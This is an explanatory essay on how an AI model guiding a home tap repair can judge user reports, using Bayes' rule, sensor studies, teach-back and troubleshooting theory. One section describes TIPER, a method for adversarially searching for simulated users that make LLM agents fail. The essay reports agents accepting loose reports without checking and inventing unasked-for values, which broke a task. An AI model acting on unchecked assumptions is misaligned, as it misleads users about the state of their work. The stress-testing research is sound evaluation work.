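A bare "yes" doesn't answer the first question. If the person answers only the second, the assistant should ask the first again by itself and not treat the missing answer as a good one.

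Questions that can't change the next step, such as whether the tap looks straight, don't belong at this stop.

### How much a report should change the estimate

The assistant starts with some estimate of the chance that a step has gone wrong, and the report should move that estimate up or down. How far depends on how much more often people give that report when the step is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of an error:

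P(error | report) = P(error) × P(report | error) ÷ [P(error) × P(report | error) + P(no error) × P(report | no error)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(report | error) is the chance of getting this report if there is an error.

These figures are also invented. Suppose 20 of every 100 people at this step have a leaking valve. When the assistant asks "Is it fine?", 95% of the people with a sound valve say "fine", and so do 60% of those with a leaking one. That is 76 people with sound valves and 12 with leaking ones. The chance of a leak after "fine" is therefore 12 in 88, or about 14%, hardly better than the 20% the assistant started with.

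Now suppose the assistant asks the person to open the tap, wait a minute and describe what comes out. Sound valves pass this test just as often, but only 15% of leaking ones do. Good reports now come from 76 sound jobs and 3 faulty ones, so the chance of a leak after a good report falls to 3 in 79, or about 4%.

| If there is a fault, the report is still good | Chance of error after a good report | Chance of error after a bad report |
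|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 17% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 67% |
| 15% of the time | 4% | 81% |

The figure in the top row comes from the emergency patients, 80% of whom didn't notice the gap in their understanding. Understanding a doctor and checking a valve are different tasks, so the row is only an illustration. But if people failed to notice leaking valves as often, the assistant would learn almost nothing from the answer "fine".

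The better question also saves more time. In the rule for a single check-in, *s* was the chance that the report reveals a fault, which is 0.4 for "Is it fine?" and 0.85 for the specific test. If the chance of a leak is 20% and the other values stay the same, "Is it fine?" saves a net 2.0 minutes on average and the specific test saves 5.6. The specific test would still be the better choice if it took the person three minutes longer.

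A vague answer matters less when a fault is unlikely to begin with. If a valve fitted by an experienced person has a 2% chance of leaking, even a vague "fine" lowers that chance to 1.3%. The assistant can save its more demanding questions for beginners, old valves, and steps where a mistake would be very expensive.

The assistant should calculate the chance of a fault separately for a hesitant answer. Suppose the people who said "fine" in the example had used two different phrases. In the sound jobs, 85% wrote "yes" and 10% wrote "yes, I think so". In the faulty jobs, 30% wrote each phrase. After a plain "yes", the chance of a leak is 6 in 74, or 8%. After "yes, I think so", it is 6 in 14, or 43%, more than twice what it was before the person answered. An assistant that treats both replies as "yes" makes the same mistake as the call-taker who heard "yes well" and moved on.

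Emergency services have had to decide what to do with unclear answers. *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a protocol from Nara, Japan, that recommends treating an unresponsive patient as a cardiac arrest case if the caller says the breathing is weak or abnormal, or can't describe it. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* offers some support for this. In calls already dispatched as arrests, more than half of the patients were in arrest for every description of breathing except one rare one. Callers expressed the same thing in many ways, such as "strained", "struggling" and "fighting for air", so call-takers had to listen for the meaning rather than set words.

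Treating every unclear answer as bad causes false alarms. In the studies covered by *Telephone-assisted CPR*, between 8% and 45% of resuscitation instructions went to callers whose patient wasn't in cardiac arrest. Emergency services accept this because missing an arrest is much worse. The assistant should likewise treat "mostly stopped" as "still running" before the person opens the pipes, but it can accept "looks about straight" for the tap, where a mistake matters less.

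The assistant can combine two reports in the same way. After "fine" and then a good result on the specific test, the chance of a leak would be about 2.4% if the two answers were independent given the state of the valves. The answer to "Are you sure it's fine?" would not meet that condition.

### TIPER: users who volunteer little

These calculations assume that the assistant notices when a report is weak. Xie, Yang and colleagues tested whether AI agents do in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (October 2026). Their method, TIPER, searches for the kind of user that a particular agent handles worst. One of its settings is telecom support, where the agent has to repair a phone that only the user can see, as in *τ²-Bench*.

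A *persona* in TIPER is a standing instruction to the user simulator about how to behave. It can't refer to the details of a single task, so the same persona works on many. TIPER looks for the persona *p* with the largest value of

*R*(*p*) = average over all tasks of (success with the usual user − success with persona *p*)

The condition is that the task stays solvable. The user may be vague, leave out details until the agent asks, or leave a wrong guess uncorrected, but may not invent facts, contradict the goal, or hang up while the agent is carrying out something it has promised. Without such a rule, a search could find users who make success impossible. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from an earlier test with difficult users and found that in 28% of them the simulated user had made an error that could spoil the task.

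The search for the telecom persona ran for 15 rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The agent works on ten practice tasks with a user who follows the current persona.
2. Another language model reads the conversations, picks out a weakness, and rewrites the persona to exploit it.
3. TIPER discards the new persona unless the agent does worse with it. It also discards the persona if more than 5% of the agent's failures on a second set of tasks involve a user who broke the rules.
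4. It keeps up to three personas that expose failures on different tasks, and draws the next starting point from them.

Finally, Xie and colleagues took the persona with the lowest score on the second set and tested it on 54 telecom tasks that they had not used in the search. The agent attempted each task three times. Two language models then reviewed every conversation, and the researchers discarded any in which either model flagged the user for breaking the rules.

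They repeated the whole search for each of seven agents:

| Agent | Success with the usual user | Success with the TIPER user | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.1% | 69.8% | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8% | 44.4% | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 77.7% | 13.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 90.1% | 53.1% | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4% | 54.9% | 39.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 80.9% | 49.4% | 31.5 |

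All seven got worse. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were so few tasks. For GPT-5.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.3 to 38.9 points. Its reliability fell even more sharply. It solved 70.4% of the tasks on all three attempts with the usual user, and half as many with the TIPER user.

The agents do seem to have caused the failures. Two people reviewed 150 of GPT-5.4's failures from five settings without knowing how the automatic judges had rated them, and a third settled disagreements. They concluded that the user had followed the rules in 148 cases, and they identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. In telecom, the user had followed the rules in all 30 cases, and the reviewers identified the agent's mistake in 29.

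To see what went wrong, Xie and colleagues paired 139 of GPT-5.4's failures with successful attempts at the same task with the usual user. Two patterns bear directly on check-ins. In *sparse information*, the user leaves out details that the agent needs. In *uncorrected assumptions*, the agent guesses wrong and the user doesn't object. Both often occurred alongside *trusting unverified user reports*, in which the agent accepts a loose description of the phone without checking it with an available diagnostic tool.

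These are associations from a selected set of failures, and the researchers dropped the cases on which their two AI judges disagreed. But the mechanism is easy to picture at the sink. The assistant writes, "Now that the water is off, disconnect the hot pipe," and the person, who has closed only one valve, doesn't notice the assumption. The assistant therefore can't take their silence as confirmation that the water is off.

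A coding task from the same study shows how bundled questions can go unanswered. The user wanted a function that turns temperature and wind speed into words such as "cold" or "breezy". The agent asked about the temperature units, the cut-off points for the words, and the style of the phrases, all in one message. The persona's instructions were to answer only the first or most concrete part of such a question, and to answer the rest if the agent asked again. The user said only that they didn't know the units. The agent made up its own cut-off points instead of asking about them again, and the program failed.

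The drop in the telecom results depended heavily on which model played the user. GPT-5.4 played the user in both the search and the main test, and the GPT-5.4 agent's score fell by 25.3 points. With the same persona, the score fell by only 4.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Each drop is measured against the agent's score when the same model played the usual user. The new simulators may have followed the persona less closely, or the search may have found a weakness in how the agent deals with GPT-5.4's way of playing it. Xie and colleagues didn't measure which of these explained the difference.

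The 25-point drop therefore doesn't predict how much real customers would lower the agent's score. It also came from a deliberate search for a bad case. In telecom, fixed types of difficult user lowered GPT-5.4's score by less. A user who wandered off the subject lowered it by 14.2 points, and an emotional one by 6.2.

The TIPER users don't seem less lifelike than the usual simulated users. On an index of how closely simulated users resemble people, they scored 73.1 in airline support and 74.3 in retail, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the usual simulator. Real people scored above 90 in both. There is no such comparison for telecom.

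The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the seven, and they may cope better. Leading models now score about 99% on the telecom test, but the users in that test are cooperative, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle someone who just replies "yeah" while fixing a sink. An agent in phone support can often ask for a diagnostic reading when it doubts a report, while an assistant in an ordinary chat has to get its evidence by asking a better question.

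### Having the person repeat the instruction

Pilots repeat a controller's clearance over the radio so the controller can listen for mistakes, which is called readback. Medicine has a similar method called teach-back. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines it as a loop in which the clinician explains something, the patient explains it back or demonstrates it, and the clinician clears up any misunderstanding and then checks again.

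Many people who should check understanding only ask whether there are any questions, but someone who has missed a key point may not know enough to ask about it. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported that they confirmed whether participants in medical studies had understood, and most of them did so by asking if there were questions. Only 35% reported using teach-back, in which participants explain the information in their own words. The staff may also have overestimated how often they checked, since an earlier study of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83% of them.

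Readback and teach-back establish grounding, but they can't show that a valve has closed. For most steps of the tap job, the assistant would learn more by asking the user what happened than by asking them to repeat the instructions.

Before an irreversible step, the order of usefulness reverses, because there is no result to look at yet. If the person is about to cut a hole in the worktop, the assistant could ask, "Before you cut, which line are you going to follow, and what did you measure it from?" This can expose a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. Asking about the measurement also brings in a fact about the worktop that the person couldn't copy from the instructions.

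### Checking without accusing anyone

A request for evidence can sound like doubt about the person. "Are you sure you closed the valve properly?" implies that they may be careless, and "Can you prove it?" implies that they may be lying. The person may well defend their earlier answer instead of checking the valve again.

*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that the clinician open teach-back with a *framing statement*, such as one that begins "I want to make sure". This puts the focus on how well clinician and patient are communicating, and may reduce any stigma the patient feels. The assistant could write, "I can't see the sink, and I want to make sure I don't send you on too early. What comes out when you open the tap?"

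The assistant can also give a reason for asking that has nothing to do with the person's skill. "Old valves often don't seal completely, even when you close them all the way" is true, and it lets either a plumber or a beginner report a leak without admitting a mistake.

Telephone support staff have an old trick of this kind. A caller asked "Is the cable plugged in?" may feel insulted and say "of course" without looking, so the support worker asks the caller to unplug the cable, blow the dust off the connector, and plug it back in. The caller has to handle the cable and can fix a loose one without embarrassment. The dust is often a pretext, and an assistant shouldn't invent reasons, but it can get the same effect honestly by saying "Unscrew the hose, check that the washer is sitting flat, and screw it back on."

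It also helps to announce the check before the work starts, for example by including "After step 4, tell me what comes out of the tap" in the first message. The question is then part of the procedure, whereas asking it after the person has written "all done" would make it look like a reaction to their answer.

The choice of verb may affect whether people do the check at all. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a scoping review, cites research in which callers agreed to attempt resuscitation 97% of the time when the call-taker proposed it with "going to" and 84% of the time with "need to" or "have to", but only 43% of the time with words such as "want to". The call-takers may have chosen softer words for callers who already seemed reluctant, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

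At the sink, this is a reason for the assistant to say "Next, open the tap and tell me what comes out" rather than "Would you like to check the valves?" The firm wording suits a check that protects the person or a neighbour. If a check only saves a few minutes, the assistant should make clear that the person can skip it.

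## How much asking can cameras and sensors replace?

To answer even a well-worded question, the person has to look, judge and type. If the assistant could get some of the facts from a photograph, a watch or a live camera, the person would have fewer questions to answer. But every sensor misses something, and the ones that take the least effort to use tend to record the most about the person's home.

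### A photograph on request

In an ordinary chat, the person can already send a photograph. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, gives an early example in which a user sends a picture of an omelette and asks whether it looks ready. The model replies that it is almost ready and suggests flipping it. When the user asks why it isn't ready yet, the model says the eggs are still runny. *Show and Guide* (2024) describes a model that uses a picture of the person's progress to write the next step.

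Neither example shows how often a photograph reveals a mistake the person missed, and nobody seems to have measured this for home repairs.

For the tap, a photograph is most useful for things that stay still and fit in the frame, such as which hose is on which valve. It is much less useful for a valve that drips every few seconds, because it may be taken between drips. It also can't show the back of a joint or how tight a nut is. Because the person chooses what to photograph, someone who has closed the dishwasher's valve by mistake may send a clear picture of that valve. The assistant should ask for a view wide enough to show where the pipes go.

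A photograph gives the person the most control over their privacy, since they see what they are sending. But taking one may interrupt them as much as typing an answer would.

### A watch that tracks the steps

The paper on the smartwatch assistant PrISM-Observer left asking the user "What are you doing?" for future work. Arakawa, Patidar and colleagues (2025) built and tested this feature in *Scaling Context-Aware Task Assistants that Learn from Demonstration*. Their assistant, PrISM, uses the microphone and motion sensor of an Apple Watch, with no camera, and talks to the person through earbuds.

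PrISM works out which step the person is on as follows:

1. A filter compares the latest sound and movement with what came before. If little is happening, the tracker assumes that the person is still on the same step and just adds to the time spent on it.
2. Otherwise, a recognition model examines about three seconds of data and gives each step a probability.
3. The tracker combines these probabilities with a map of the task, which contains the likely order of the steps and how long each one takes. If someone making a latte has just steamed the milk, for example, a pouring sound probably means that they are filling the cup, not the jug.
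4. The tracker stores a probability for each step and each length of time the person may have spent on it, along with the most likely sequence of steps leading up to it.

Someone has to demonstrate the task first, but one demonstration can be enough to get started. A language model then fills in the map by suggesting 20 reasonable orders for the steps. Arakawa and colleagues measured accuracy moment by moment with an F1 score, which falls when the tracker misses a step or reports one wrongly. After one demonstration, PrISM scored 49.7% on making a latte, compared with 13.1% for their earlier tracker. On dressing a wound, it scored only 14.0%.

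PrISM asks "Can you tell me what you are doing?" when the *entropy* of its probabilities passes a threshold. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum covers all the possibilities. The entropy is 0.47 if the tracker gives one step a 90% chance and another 10%, and 2 if it gives four steps 25% each. The researchers set the threshold so that PrISM would cross it about twice per session in the training data, and they allowed at most two such questions per session.

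When the person answers, a language model decides whether the conversation reveals a current, past or future step, and which one. The tracker then assigns zero probability to every sequence of steps that contradicts the answer. In one session, the person replied that they had just wiped the steam wand, so PrISM could discard the sequences in which they had not yet reached the wand. It then told them to throw away the towel.

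Setting a probability to zero based on someone's answer treats that answer as certain. This is reasonable when they say what their hands are doing, but too strong when they say that a valve is shut. The language model can also misread the answer, although it interpreted 92% of exchanges correctly and later exchanges usually fixed its mistakes.

### The latte study

Arakawa and colleagues asked 20 people who had never used the espresso machine to make a latte, a 19-step task. One group had the full PrISM assistant. The other had a passive version that answered questions but did not ask any, give reminders or use the conversation to update its tracker.

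| | Passive version | PrISM |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 45.4% | 71.3% |
| Inappropriate responses | 27.1% | 9.4% |
| Average time to make the latte | 634 seconds | 482 seconds |
| Usability score out of 100 | 68.5 | 83.3 |

The difference in time could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Most inappropriate responses came from a wrong guess about the current step. A passive assistant that had lost track would answer "What's next?" with the wrong instruction.

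We don't know how much of the improvement came from PrISM's questions, because the experiment had no version without them. PrISM also used people's replies to its reminders and their unprompted comments about their work. It interrupted about four times per session, and around half of those interruptions were reminders.

The researchers also didn't measure annoyance directly. They interviewed people and gave them a questionnaire about workload, on which PrISM did significantly better. In another study, six beginners made a latte on four different days. They said one or two questions were acceptable even after they had learned the task, and one participant found that being asked brought their attention back to the task. Because PrISM could ask only twice, we can't tell from these results how people would react to five or ten questions.

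PrISM's trigger also differs from the rule for a single check-in, because entropy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. PrISM may ask whether someone is wiping the counter or rinsing a cloth if the tracker can't distinguish the two, even though the answer hardly matters. If the tracker assigns a 95% probability that someone has finished closing the valves, PrISM probably won't ask, even though a valve left open could flood the cabinet.

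### What a watch misses

A sensor can identify which step someone is on without detecting how it turned out. One person using PrISM brewed the espresso into the milk jug and steamed the milk in the cup. The movements and sounds may have been much the same as in a correct attempt, and the watch could not see the containers. For the tap, a watch might detect that someone had turned two handles, but not whether the valves had sealed.

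PrISM also assumes that people do one step at a time and do nothing outside the list. The second assumption often fails in real repairs, for example when a nut has seized and the person goes to find some oil. A check-in is most useful at moments like these.

*Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a watch-based assistant that guides people through assembling a table or making soup. It counts screws and times the stirring, so the person doesn't have to report either. But it sometimes mistakes screwing for drilling. Mahfuz and colleagues warn that it could mistake turning a doorknob for turning a stove knob, has trouble telling radishes from carrots, and wouldn't notice if the tabletop fell on someone's foot.

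Both groups chose a watch partly because it is more private than a camera. Mahfuz and colleagues also process everything on a local device, so no recordings go to the cloud. But a microphone that stays on throughout a job picks up conversations, including those of people who never agreed to being monitored. PrISM has no wake word and monitors the sound continuously for speech.

### Can a model see when a step is finished?

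A head-mounted camera brings the assistant closest to the position of the instructor who could watch the Lego builder, but the assistant also has to understand what it sees.

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could judge when to move on to the next step, using recordings of people who wore a mixed-reality headset for tasks such as making coffee and binding a notebook. The assistant in the recordings had waited for people to tell it when to continue. The researchers marked the periods when the objects were in the right state for the step to count as finished, then worked out when each model would have moved on. Their two main measures, over 1,179 steps, were how often the model would have moved on at a wrong moment and how much of the possible waiting time it would have saved.

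| Method | Steps where it moved on wrongly | Possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Timer set to an expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Timer set to an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one image per second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video so far, checked every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to look | 11.0% | 31.9% |

In the last row, the model estimated how long the step would take, looked again after that time, and either moved on or made a new estimate. Only this method in the table beat the slower timer on both measures, but it would still have moved on wrongly in about one step in nine.

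Frequent checking gives a model more chances to be wrong. Each step had about 27 checks on average. If a model wrongly answered "yes" in 1% of checks and its errors were independent, it would have a 24% chance of at least one wrong "yes" in 27 checks. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring images look alike, but the problem remains. Gemini's answers about the video were right 82.6% of the time, the best result for individual checks, yet it moved on wrongly in nearly half the steps. Andrist and colleagues found that waiting for two or three consecutive "yes" answers could reduce such errors but would lose some of the time saved.

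Even the researchers could not always tell from the recordings whether a screw was tight or whether someone had crushed the mint enough for a drink. In those cases they trusted the person and counted the step as finished when the person stopped. So a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can tell whether a screw is tight.

### Can it see when something is wrong?

Mistakes are harder to recognise than finished steps. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Qualcomm Interactive Cooking test, which uses recordings of people following recipes and sometimes getting them wrong. A model had to recognise each finished step and each mistake within a 30-second window around the right moment.

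The best model without special training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised 23.1% of finished steps. It caught 22% of the mistakes, but only about 1% of its alarms were correct. Several other models tended to mark steps as finished before they were. LiveMamba, a small model that the researchers trained for the job, recognised 31.5% of finished steps. Its alarms were correct 17% of the time, but it caught only 10% of the mistakes. Many of the mistakes were hard to see, such as using a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon.

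LiveMamba recognised 51.0% of finished steps when the researchers tested each step separately. In a continuous session, a model that misses the end of one step is still checking for it when the person starts the next, so one error leads to others.

Researchers at Meta got better results by training larger models. In *Plan, Watch, Recover*, Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models clips from six collections of recordings and had them choose between speaking and staying silent. The main score combines performance on both choices and is zero if a model always makes the same one. No model that the researchers had not trained averaged more than 0.51 out of 1. Two that they trained, each with a separate planner to keep track of the steps, reached 0.76 and 0.83.

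One of the six collections contains new smart-glasses recordings of people making scripted mistakes, such as skipping or swapping steps. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 72.1% of these mistakes without a written plan of the task, but 28.4% with one. Kundu and colleagues explain that a plan makes an untrained model more likely to stay silent when it should speak up. This matters for the tap because the 18 steps the assistant sent the person are a plan.

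A high detection rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 caught 99.2% of the mistakes without a plan, but only because it interrupted almost constantly. The better of the trained models on this test, based on Llama 4, caught 78.7% with a plan from its own planner. With a perfect plan it caught 99.6%, so most of its remaining errors came from the planner's failure to track the task, not from the camera.

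*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports a broader test, with recordings of cooking, exercise, household jobs and work with equipment. At 22% of the moments tested, Gemini 3 Pro stayed silent when it should have spoken, and at 19% it spoke when it should have stayed silent. Its average score was 33.0 out of 100 when the next instruction was due, but 20.2 when it should have pointed out an error. In one recording, several models gave the next instruction when they should have warned a person making pizza to use marinara sauce, not salsa.

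Liu and colleagues normally gave the models a correct record of the conversation so far. On a smaller set of recordings, Gemini 3 Pro had to rely on its own earlier messages instead, and its missed responses rose from 23.1% to 36.4% of the moments tested.

Combining cameras with other sensors may help an assistant identify which step the user is on. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used video, sound and head movement from smart glasses, along with a record of completed steps. The record helps to separate actions that look alike, such as putting a tea bag in a mug and leaving it to steep. The system identified the current step 25.2% more accurately than the best alternative tested, and 90% of the 20 people in the user study found it useful.

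None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Scores on recordings also may not predict how well a model helps someone in real time. They did not in *User-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs for Activity Assistance*, where 18 people cooked with help from models that saw through their camera glasses.

### The privacy cost of video

Continuous video takes the least effort from the person once it is running, but it also records the most. A camera on the person's head films their family, their post and the inside of their cupboards, though one under the sink might capture little of interest. In *Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* (2023), people who cooked with a voice assistant liked the idea of a camera that could follow their progress, but the researchers raised privacy as a problem to solve first. Mahfuz and colleagues point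 out that processing video on the device needs bulky hardware, while sending it to the cloud exposes it to others.

Workers may not be free to refuse to be filmed. Andrist and colleagues warn that employers could use the same technology to watch workers and push them to go faster. For a single home repair, asking for one photograph at a risky step seems better than filming the whole job. Video makes more sense for someone who can't easily type or take pictures, or for a long job with many hidden parts.

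### Which facts still need a question

| What the assistant needs to know | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which hose is on which valve | Photograph | It stays still and the person can frame it |
| Which step the person is on | Watch or video, with a question if unclear | Movement and sound give useful clues |
| Whether a nut is tight | The person tries to turn it | Force is hard to judge by eye |
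| Whether there is a smell of burning | Question | Cameras, microphones and motion sensors can't detect it |
| Whether the person is in pain or too tired to go on | Question | Only the person can feel it |
| What happened before the recording began or out of view | Question | The sensors have no record of it |

When a sensor can provide some evidence, the assistant has to decide whether it is good enough to replace the question. Let *m* be the chance that the sensor misses a fault. The other letters have the same meaning as in the rule for a single check-in. If false alarms cost the same either way, relying on the sensor is better when

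*m* < (1 − *s*) + *c*/(*p·L*)

The first part is the chance that the person's report would miss the fault. The second is how much more often the sensor can miss it and still be the better choice, because it saves an interruption. In the earlier invented valve example, a beginner has a 15% chance of a leak that would waste 40 minutes, so the sensor can miss up to 37% of leaks. If a leak would waste 200 minutes because it would damage a neighbour's ceiling, the limit falls to 23%. The more time a fault would waste, the closer the sensor's accuracy must be to that of a good question.

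This calculation leaves out how the person reacts. A question makes them look at the sink, but if the assistant announces that the water is off, they may not check. In the earlier example, the self-check missed 15 of 50 leaking valves. If a camera misses 40% of leaks and people skip the self-check because they trust it, 20 leaks go unnoticed, five more than with no camera. Andrist and colleagues likewise treat moving on too early as the most serious error a model can make, because it can confuse the person and cause further mistakes.

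The assistant can reduce this risk by stating its guess as a condition. PrISM does this with replies such as "If you have brewed espresso, the next step is...", which let the person notice and correct a wrong guess. Andrist and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask "are you ready?" instead of moving on by itself, or wait until several signs agree.

Sensors can also help the assistant time the questions it still needs to ask. If the camera shows that the person has let go of the second valve, the assistant can ask while their hands are free and mention what it has seen: "Both handles look closed from here. What comes out when you open the old tap?"

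## What should the assistant do after a bad report, or none?

The person has fitted the tap, opened the valves and pressed a tissue against each joint, and now writes "The left one's wet." Finding the cause may take several messages, and water will drip into the cabinet in the meantime, so the assistant should help the person deal with the water first.

### Making the situation safe

The reply should start with "Close the left valve and put a bowl under the joint." If water has reached a socket, it should first tell the person to keep their hands out of the cabinet until they have switched off the power at the fuse box. The urgent instruction has to come first because the person may put the phone down after one sentence, and the assistant can't call them back.

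The assistant should then tell the user to stop working. Someone who sees a drip may keep tightening the nut until something cracks, so the assistant can add "Don't tighten anything yet" to its reply.

Next, the assistant should find the latest point at which a result, not just the word "done", showed that the work was right. If the person said before step 16 that the hose with the red mark was on the hot valve, the assistant can rule out swapped hoses. Even if they also said that neither nut moved under their fingers, a nut could still be too loose to hold back water. If nobody has confirmed anything since step 4, the fault could be in any later step.

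Sometimes the person should return to a safe state before anyone looks for a cause. If water runs from a pipe they have just disconnected, they can close the main stopcock to stop it, then either carry on or call a plumber.

Language models don't reliably put safety first. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but the researchers found that some of its low-scoring answers recommended disk repair tools before the person had copied the failing drive, or described hazardous battery work without saying where an amateur should stop. Copying the drive, like closing the valve, should come first. A language model did the scoring and each model answered each question only once, so the study is better evidence of what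 goes wrong than of how often.

### Which repair to try first

Once the water is off, the assistant has to choose what the person should try. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) develops a practical version of decision-theoretic troubleshooting, a method for finding the plan with the lowest expected cost of getting a device to work, so knowing the cause is useful only if it lowers that cost.

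In the simplest case, each repair has a probability *p* of solving the problem and a cost *C*. Trying repairs in order costs on average

*C*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)·*C*₂ + (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)·*C*₃ + …

The person always does the first repair, does the second only if the first fails, and so on. Going from the highest *p*/*C* to the lowest gives the lowest average cost. To see why, take two neighbouring repairs, A and B. Doing A first avoids the cost of B whenever A works, which saves *p*(A)·*C*(B) on average. Doing B first saves *p*(B)·*C*(A). A should go first if its saving is larger, which is true when *p*(A)/*C*(A) is larger than *p*(B)/*C*(B).

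For the wet joint, with invented figures:

| Possible cause | Chance | Time to fix | Chance of success per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose nut | 30% | 2 minutes | 15% |
| Damaged hose | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| Misplaced washer | 20% | 5 minutes | 4% |

In this order, the expected time is 2 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 10 minutes. If the person starts with the most likely cause, the hose, and then tries the nut and the washer, the expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 12 minutes. So the nut should come first, even though the hose is a more likely cause.

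Heckerman and colleagues also include calling for service as an option, which they assume always fixes the device. The troubleshooter should call as soon as 1 divided by the cost of the call is higher than *p*/*C* for every remaining repair. If a plumber's visit is as bad as losing 60 minutes, a ten-minute repair is worth trying only if it has at least a one in six chance of working. This rule is for deciding when a repair has become a waste of time, so a person who lacks the skill to work on gas or mains electricity should call a professional however likely the repair seems to work.

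### When to ask a question first

The assistant could instead ask the person to dry the hose and the nut, open the valve briefly, and say where water first appears. In the method of Heckerman and colleagues, a question is worth asking only if asking and then repairing has a lower expected cost than starting on the repairs.

If the question takes one minute and settles whether the hose is at fault, then half the time the person learns that it is and spends 10 minutes replacing it. Otherwise the nut is now 60% likely to be at fault and the washer 40%, so the repairs take 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 minutes on average. The average total is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, two fewer than without the question. A three-minute question would save no time on average.

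The saving depends heavily on how reliable the answer is. If the person names the wrong place one time in five, the expected total rises to 9.7 minutes, and the question saves only about 20 seconds. When reports are doubtful, it is often better to tighten the nut and see whether that fixes the problem.

The assistant can also suggest a change to the set-up that helps narrow down the fault. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) gives the example of a computer that can't print over a network. Starting with the best repair would take 13.62 minutes on average, and starting with the best ordinary question would take 13.71. Switching the computer to print locally takes two minutes, including switching back, but it narrows down the possible faults enough to reduce the expected total to 12.98 minutes. In the paper's simulations, allowing such changes cut the average repair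 time from 14.4 minutes to 13.4. If the person at the sink can't tell which side is dripping, they can close the hot valve and see whether the drip stops.

Heckerman and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated cars that would not start. The average cost per car was $154, compared with $298 for a fixed order of repairs and $457 for a random one. A mechanic who knew the fault in advance would have spent $127. However, the method had the correct probabilities, because the model it used also generated the faults. An assistant has to guess how often hoses fail, so it should expect a smaller advantage.

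### Where the simple rule fails

The ratio rule gives the best order only if exactly one thing is wrong, each repair addresses a different fault, the costs never change, and nobody asks questions along the way. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (Ottosen and Jensen, 2010) lists three more assumptions: repeating a failed repair won't help, no repair introduces a new fault, and testing the device costs almost nothing.

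A dripping joint can violate nearly all of these. A beginner who misplaced the washer may also have left the nut loose, and overtightening the nut can ruin a sound washer.

Testing each repair adds five minutes, because a slow leak takes that long to show. This raises the expected time without a question from 10 minutes to 19.5, while asking the one-minute question brings it down to 14. Questions are more valuable when testing is slow, because they save tests as well as repairs. If the wait were longer than ten minutes, the best place to start would be the hose instead of the nut.

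The time a repair takes also changes once something is in pieces. Replacing the hose means undoing the joint that contains the washer. If reseating the washer then takes one extra minute instead of five, the person should do both before closing the joint, which lowers the average time from 10 minutes to 9.7. Ottosen and Jensen give a fast way to find the best order when the person has to open some parts of a device to reach others, but it requires that a repair can be tested while the device is still open. It doesn't apply here because a water joint has to be closed before anyone can test it.

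In general, the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of faults grows. Heckerman and colleagues report that a full plan for only five parts and three observations has nearly 340,000 possible endings.

Even a good approximation to the best plan can be hard to compute. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* (Lín, 2013) considers repairs that can each fix several faults. Recalculating the ratios after each failed repair and choosing the repair with the highest ratio never costs more than four times as much as the best plan. Lín proves that no fast method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for many problems thought to be hard. If the plan may include questions, the best possible guarantee gets worse as the number of faults grows.

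If a problem under a sink has three possible causes, the assistant can compare all six orders for checking them. The results matter more for a boiler or a car, where the assistant should recalculate its plan after each report and not promise that the plan is the best one.

### When a repair changes the evidence

Once the person tightens the nut, their earlier report of water appearing at its lower edge is out of date. Heckerman and colleagues delete every earlier observation that a repair could have changed. The assistant should likewise ask the person to check again. The person should dry the joint first, because old water on the outside would also wet the tissue.

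The assistant should keep the facts that the repair could not have changed, such as the age of the hose. A failed repair is also evidence about the cause. If tightening the nut would certainly have fixed a loose nut, the failure rules out the nut, and the hose is now 71% likely to be the cause and the washer 29%.

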